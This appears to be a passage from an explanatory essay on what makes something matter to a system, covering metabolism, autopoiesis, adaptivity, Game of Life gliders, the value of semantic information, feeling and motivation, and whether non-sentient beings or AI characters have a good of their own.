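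He traced the need to metabolism. An animal's body constantly breaks down and has to be rebuilt from food, so the animal exists only as long as the rebuilding continues. A torpedo doesn't have to do anything to remain a torpedo and can sit idle on a rack. It loses nothing if it misses the ship, and it is destroyed if it hits.

Jonas's contrast is a little too sharp, because a living thing can still exist while its metabolism is stopped. Clinics keep human embryos in this state for years in liquid nitrogen and then thaw them. But this works only at very low temperatures and after careful preparation. Unlike the torpedo, an embryo whose metabolism stopped in a warm room would soon decay.

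It is harder to say how Jonas knew that an animal's needs matter to it. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), he held that experience, rather than scientific explanation, shows us that purposes are real. That may be convincing about hunger in people and dogs, but it gives us no way to check whether anything matters to a bacterium or a machine. Later writers tried to provide a test by describing how a system must be organised for something to be at stake for it.

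### Networks that make their own parts

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are *autopoietic*, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own parts, including a boundary, and those parts keep the network running. In a cell, enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart.

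Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of this in 1974. It resembles a cellular automaton, except that its elements wander about the grid. When two "substrate" elements come close to a catalyst, they combine into a "link". Links join into a chain, which can close around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the chain, but links can't. Every link eventually decays, and when one in the chain does, a loose link from inside can drift in and fill the gap. When Barry McMullin and Varela tried to reproduce the model in 1997, they found that these repairs depended on a rule in the original program that the paper hadn't mentioned. The rule stopped loose links inside the chain from bonding with one another, which would have made them useless for repairs.

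Maturana and Varela at first denied that autopoietic systems had purposes. They thought purposes belonged to an observer's description of the system. Varela later changed his mind, and in *Life after Kant* (2002) he and Andreas Weber argued that an organism has a purpose of its own, because it has to keep producing itself and its surroundings can help or hinder it.

In 2005, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that autopoiesis alone can't explain how conditions can be better or worse for a system. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't. A bacterium in a rich sugar solution and one in a thin solution both do, and nothing in the definition makes one better off. Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can respond differently depending on whether it is moving towards or away from the limit at which it would fall apart, and it turns back before reaching that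 limit. A bacterium does roughly this when it tumbles more often as the sugar thins out, long before it starves.

### Tremors, kittens and gliding birds

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turned these ideas into three conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by a norm of its own.

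Three of their examples each fail a different condition. A gas in a container isn't an individual, because only the container holds it together. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets one of its needs, but the mother is the one acting. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from their own body, but they aren't governed by any norm. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

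The first condition concerns who draws a system's boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on forever. They propose a test that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. A system consists of processes that depend on one another, so that any of them would run down if we isolated it from the rest. Such a system may need sunlight, but sunlight isn't part of it, because the sun doesn't depend on the system.

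A system can be an active source without supplying the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it while making small wing movements. A person who dives off a cliff falls almost the same way as one who slips, but the diver's muscles started the fall. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask whether the system changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings interact.

The same network produces both the individual and the norm. If the network can collapse, some conditions are good for it and others are bad, regardless of who is observing it. As Jonas wrote of metabolism in 1968, "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". This also suggests an answer to the earlier question about *E. coli*. When the cell swims towards some chemicals that it can barely use, it is making a mistake by the standard of its own upkeep.

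Here is how five systems do on the three conditions:

```
                          individual    active source    own norm
bacterium                    yes             yes            yes
flame                        yes             no             yes
hurricane                    yes             no             yes
thermostat                   no              yes            no
computer that monitors
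  its battery                no              yes            no
```

A candle flame sustains itself, as an organism does. Its heat turns wax into vapour, the vapour burns and produces more heat, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen. Each process would stop without the others, and the flame goes out if it gets too cool. But the flame does nothing to prevent a draught from blowing it out. A hurricane also sustains itself, since its winds speed up the evaporation that feeds it, but it doesn't steer towards warm water, and it often weakens itself by stirring up cold water from below.

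One could dispute the "no" for the flame, because drawing in air changes its surroundings in a way that keeps it burning. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the person modelling a system often has to choose what counts as changing the conditions of an interaction and what counts as part of the interaction. Di Paolo's requirement is stricter, and the flame clearly fails it.

The thermostat controls the flow of heat as the bird controls its glide, but its metal strip and switch don't keep each other in existence, and we choose the number on the dial. The computer resembles an organism more closely. At 10 per cent charge it dims its screen, and at 5 per cent it saves its memory to disk and shuts down. This resembles adaptivity because the computer acts before it reaches the limit, but its chips don't depend on the program that monitors the battery. If the battery does go flat, we can plug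 the computer in and start it again. The 5 per cent threshold is also a fixed norm, applied whatever state the whole computer is in, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that a part which regulates by such a norm acts as an outside constraint on the system.

As Tomczyk also notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, the definition does not require an agent to be alive. She uses the three conditions to argue that groups of people, and people combined with machines, can be autonomous agents. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that a habit might sustain itself somewhat as a metabolism does, with each performance making the next more likely, and that robots might have norms of this kind. They exclude systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside. Shannon's chess program is such a system, and a trained network is too, at least at first sight.

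### How to ruin a glider

We can examine these ideas in complete detail in the Game of Life, where the physics is a single rule. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has spent years studying the glider this way. The cells that make up a glider change at every step, so he treats events, such as a cell coming to life or staying dead, as its parts. According to *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), he sorts what can happen to a cell into five kinds of local process. He then checks whether the processes in a glider produce one another and form a boundary.

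They do both, so Beer counts the glider as autopoietic within the physics of the Game of Life. He also counts the blinker, a row of three live cells that flips between horizontal and vertical, and the block, a square of four live cells that never changes. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) adopts the hypothesis that every stable, repeating or travelling pattern qualifies, without proving it. Each cell in a block does stay alive because of the other three, but if a block can be autopoietic, Di Paolo was right that motivation requires more than autopoiesis.

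*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides everything that could happen to a glider into what destroys it and what doesn't. Here is a small version of that exercise. In the picture, # is a live cell and the dots are the dead cells among and next to the live ones. The other marks show the 24 cells just outside, which are the only ones that can affect the glider or its edge at the next step:

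```
  o o o o o
  o . . . x o
o x . # . . x
o . . . # . x
o . # # # . x
o . . . . . x
o x x x x x o
```

Suppose the only live cell outside is one of the 24. If it is one of the 13 marked o, it dies at the next step and the glider carries on unaffected. If it is one of the 11 marked x, the next pattern isn't a glider. For example, a live cell at the x near the left end of the third row gives the dead cell diagonally below it, to the right, a fourth live neighbour, so that cell stays dead instead of coming to life. The result is the pattern we got earlier by deleting the topmost cell, which ends as a motionless ring. Nine of the eleven dangerous places lie along the right-hand and bottom edges, where the glider is heading.

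The 24 cells can be alive or dead in 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million. Some change the glider without destroying it. In this example four stray cells do so:

```
step 0            step 1
. . . . # .       . . . . . .
. . # . . .       . . . # . .
. . . # . .       . # . # . .
. # # # . .       . . # # . .
. . . . . .       . . . . . .
. # # . # .       . . . . . .
```

The strays are gone, leaving a glider one row higher than usual, in a shape it normally takes two steps to reach. So the glider's later path depends on what it met. Beer describes such responses with the words "knowledge" and "cognitive domain", which Maturana and Varela had used for living things. For the glider, they refer to which surroundings it survives and how it changes in them.

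In *Bittorio revisited* (2019), Beer follows the influence in both directions and, for very small grids, works out every life a glider can have. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* studies how the number of gliders changes on grids that start from random cells, as chance collisions create some and destroy others.

Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul's *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* uses a glider's own organisation to derive the limits within which it can survive. Nobody set those limits, unlike the temperature on the thermostat's dial. In that limited sense, the marks in the first picture show what is good and bad for the glider. But the glider isn't adaptive, because it moves into an x as readily as into an o. Lenia patterns that regain their shape after a collision come closer to being adaptive, though they don't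 seem to anticipate damage.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Adaptivity depends on information, because a system can't avoid a danger unless something in it varies with the danger. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) measure how much a system has at stake in its information about its surroundings. They imagine destroying the correlation between the system's internal state and its surroundings, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring how much this reduces the system's ability to stay in existence.

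They measure existence by entropy, which is low when a system is very likely to be in one of a few states and high when it could be in any of a great many. A living cell must keep its molecules in one of relatively few arrangements, and a decayed one can be in almost any. If p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x after the chosen time, its entropy is

S(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The value of the information is then

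ΔV = S(p after scrambling) − S(p without scrambling)

Suppose food is in one of two places, and an animal has time to visit only one. A living animal is equally likely to be in any of 4 states, and a dead one in any of 1,024. If the animal knows where the food is, it always lives, and its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If we scramble its knowledge, it dies half the time. Its entropy is then 1 bit for whether it is alive, plus ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits for which state it is in, or 7 bits in total. The information was therefore worth 7 − 2 = 5 bits.

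Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply the idea to rocks by imagining many of them in different fields. If we swap the rocks around and wait a year, about as many will have crumbled as if we had left them alone. A rock's state may contain information about its field, but the rock's survival doesn't depend on that information. Similarly, if we move a hurricane to another part of a warm ocean, under an equally cool sky, it will be much the same an hour later as if it had stayed where it was. But if we take birds that have hidden food for the winter and put them in each other's forests, their memories no longer match the hiding places, and more of them die.

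The measure can also separate useful information from useless. In one simulation, food is in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle knowing which. That knowledge is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it never needs to tell the three middle places apart, and only 1.37 bits affect its survival. Scrambling all 2.32 bits raises the agent's entropy by 22.1 bits.

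By this measure, the information a torpedo detects about a ship has negative value, because the torpedo would be less likely to blow up without it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also find a negative value for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. They regard the bacterium as malfunctioning, but the torpedo is doing what its makers wanted. That supports Jonas's claim that the torpedo's target isn't an end of its own.

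Kolchinsky and Wolpert's result for the hurricane depends on where we move it. They swap hurricanes only among places with warm water. If we included deserts, the swap would put many hurricanes over dry land, where they would soon die out, and the match between hurricanes and warm seas would look like valuable information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their measure depends on the range of situations we start from, the timescale, and the boundary of the system. They suggest choosing all three to make the measure as large as possible, which might let us find agents automatically, but they leave testing this to future work.

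They also acknowledge that the scientist chooses how to measure existence. Entropy is a rough measure, because a person who turned into a rhinoceros would still have low entropy. For the computer with the battery monitor, the choice of measure decides the result, because false readings hardly affect the hardware but can cause the computer to lose the unsaved contents of its memory.

Unlike selected functions, the measure doesn't depend on the past. So from the moment he leaves the swamp, the Swampman has as much at stake as Davidson would, which seems right.

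Survival can't be all that matters to a system. A hunger striker and a parent who runs into a burning house are both highly motivated to do something that could kill them, and a honeybee that stings a bear dies. We could explain the bee by treating the colony as the system, but the hunger striker may be acting alone. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that she is maintaining her identity and commitments instead of her body. That may be true, but if norms can come from anything a person sustains, self-maintenance doesn't explain much about what she wants.

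Wolfram's box of uploaded minds is another difficulty. The uploaded woman who looks for her glass of water has no metabolism, and somebody else keeps the computer running. If the copy is good enough for her to feel thirsty, it is hard to believe that she doesn't want a drink.

### Is motivation a feeling?

That example suggests that what matters to a system is what it feels. Mark Solms, a South African neuropsychologist, develops a similar view in *The Hidden Spring* (2021). He thinks an organism learns from its feelings how well it is meeting its needs. The body does most of its regulation without feelings. We breathe all night without noticing, but if carbon dioxide builds up in our blood, we feel a desperate hunger for air and have to act, for example by leaving the room. Solms argues that feeling makes the most urgent need stand out and guides us when no automatic response will do.

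This fits the woman in the locked room. Her kidneys retain water in much the same way each time. To get a drink, she could try the door, shout or break a window, and thirst keeps her going until something works. That would explain why only her thirst involves wanting.

Solms gives a good account of what feeling might be for, but other mechanisms could do the same job. A computer's operating system also has to rank competing demands, such as an overheating chip, a low battery and a waiting user, and as far as anyone knows it does so without feeling anything. We therefore can't infer that motivation requires feeling from the fact that feeling is useful. If motivation does require feeling, that must be because of what it means for something to matter.

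Many philosophers think that people can have desires without feeling them. For example, a woman in dreamless sleep still wants her daughter to pass an exam. There is also some experimental evidence. In 2005 the psychologists Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger flashed happy or angry faces at people too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty people poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after angry ones, but reported no difference in mood. Effects of unnoticed images have often been hard to repeat, so this is modest support. If the result holds up, the faces changed how much these people wanted the drink without changing how they felt.

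These cases show that a desire needn't come with a feeling at the time. They don't show that a being with no feelings at all could have desires, because everyone in them was capable of feeling. The sleeping woman, for example, will be pleased or disappointed when the results arrive. Someone who thinks motivation needs feeling can require only the capacity to feel, and so accept that the sleeping woman has a desire but deny that the thermostat does. Whether the bacterium has desires remains uncertain. It has something at stake in finding food, but nobody knows of any reason to think that hunger feels like anything to it.

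### The good of a can opener

If a system has ends of its own, we might owe it something. The philosopher Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism is a "teleological center of life" with a good of its own. Driving a bulldozer over a tree's roots harms the tree even though the tree doesn't care, and we can work out what is good for the tree without asking whether it suits us. Taylor thought we should therefore respect all living things. He excluded machines because their ends come from the people who make them.

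John Basl and Ronald Sandler challenged the exclusion of artefacts in *The Good of Non-sentient Entities* (2013). If a tree has a good because selection gave its parts functions, then artefacts should have one too, since people select designs for what they do. Basl and Sandler also considered a bacterium built in a laboratory. Its ends would come from its makers, but it would seem odd to deny that a poison was bad for it when the same poison was bad for a structurally identical natural bacterium. If getting its ends from its makers doesn't prevent the bacterium from having a good, it doesn't prevent a can opener from having one either.

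A defender of Taylor can reply with Jonas's argument that the synthetic bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself, while the can opener doesn't. Rust makes a can opener worse at opening cans, but nothing the can opener does is directed at staying free of rust. This distinguishes the two without appealing to their origins. It doesn't help much with the glider, whose own organisation determines what would destroy it. If that were enough to give the glider a morally important good, clearing the screen during a Game of Life could do serious moral harm by destroying many gliders.

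Most people would conclude that something can be good for a system without giving us any reason to provide it. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have interests. A boy who kicks a stone along a road does it no harm, but a mouse would suffer if he kicked it. Basl himself accepts that machines have interests in a thin sense but denies that these matter morally, a point he made in the title of his 2014 paper, *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*.

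Chalmers thinks a being can matter morally even if it can't suffer or enjoy anything. In *Reality+* (2022) he imagines Vulcans, conscious beings who reason and pursue goals but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a planet full of them to save one person with ordinary feelings. If he is right, a conscious being's goals matter morally even when it wouldn't mind failing to achieve them.

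Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini go further in *AI Wellbeing*. Their main example is a simulated town that researchers at Stanford University and Google built in 2023, in which a language model controlled 25 characters. Each character made plans from a written memory. The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited others, who passed the news on and turned up at the right time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on several leading theories such a character has beliefs and desires. Some philosophers hold that getting what you desire is good for you. If that is right, things can go well or badly for Isabella even if she feels nothing.

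The argument depends on what Dennett called a small step, from goal-directed behaviour to desire. Isabella's planning is flexible, which makes that step more tempting than it is with a chess program. But if no guests had come to the party, the only lasting difference to her would have been some sentences in her memory file, which she would have used as readily as any others. Jonas would say that she needed nothing from the party, and Singer would say that its failure couldn't have hurt her.
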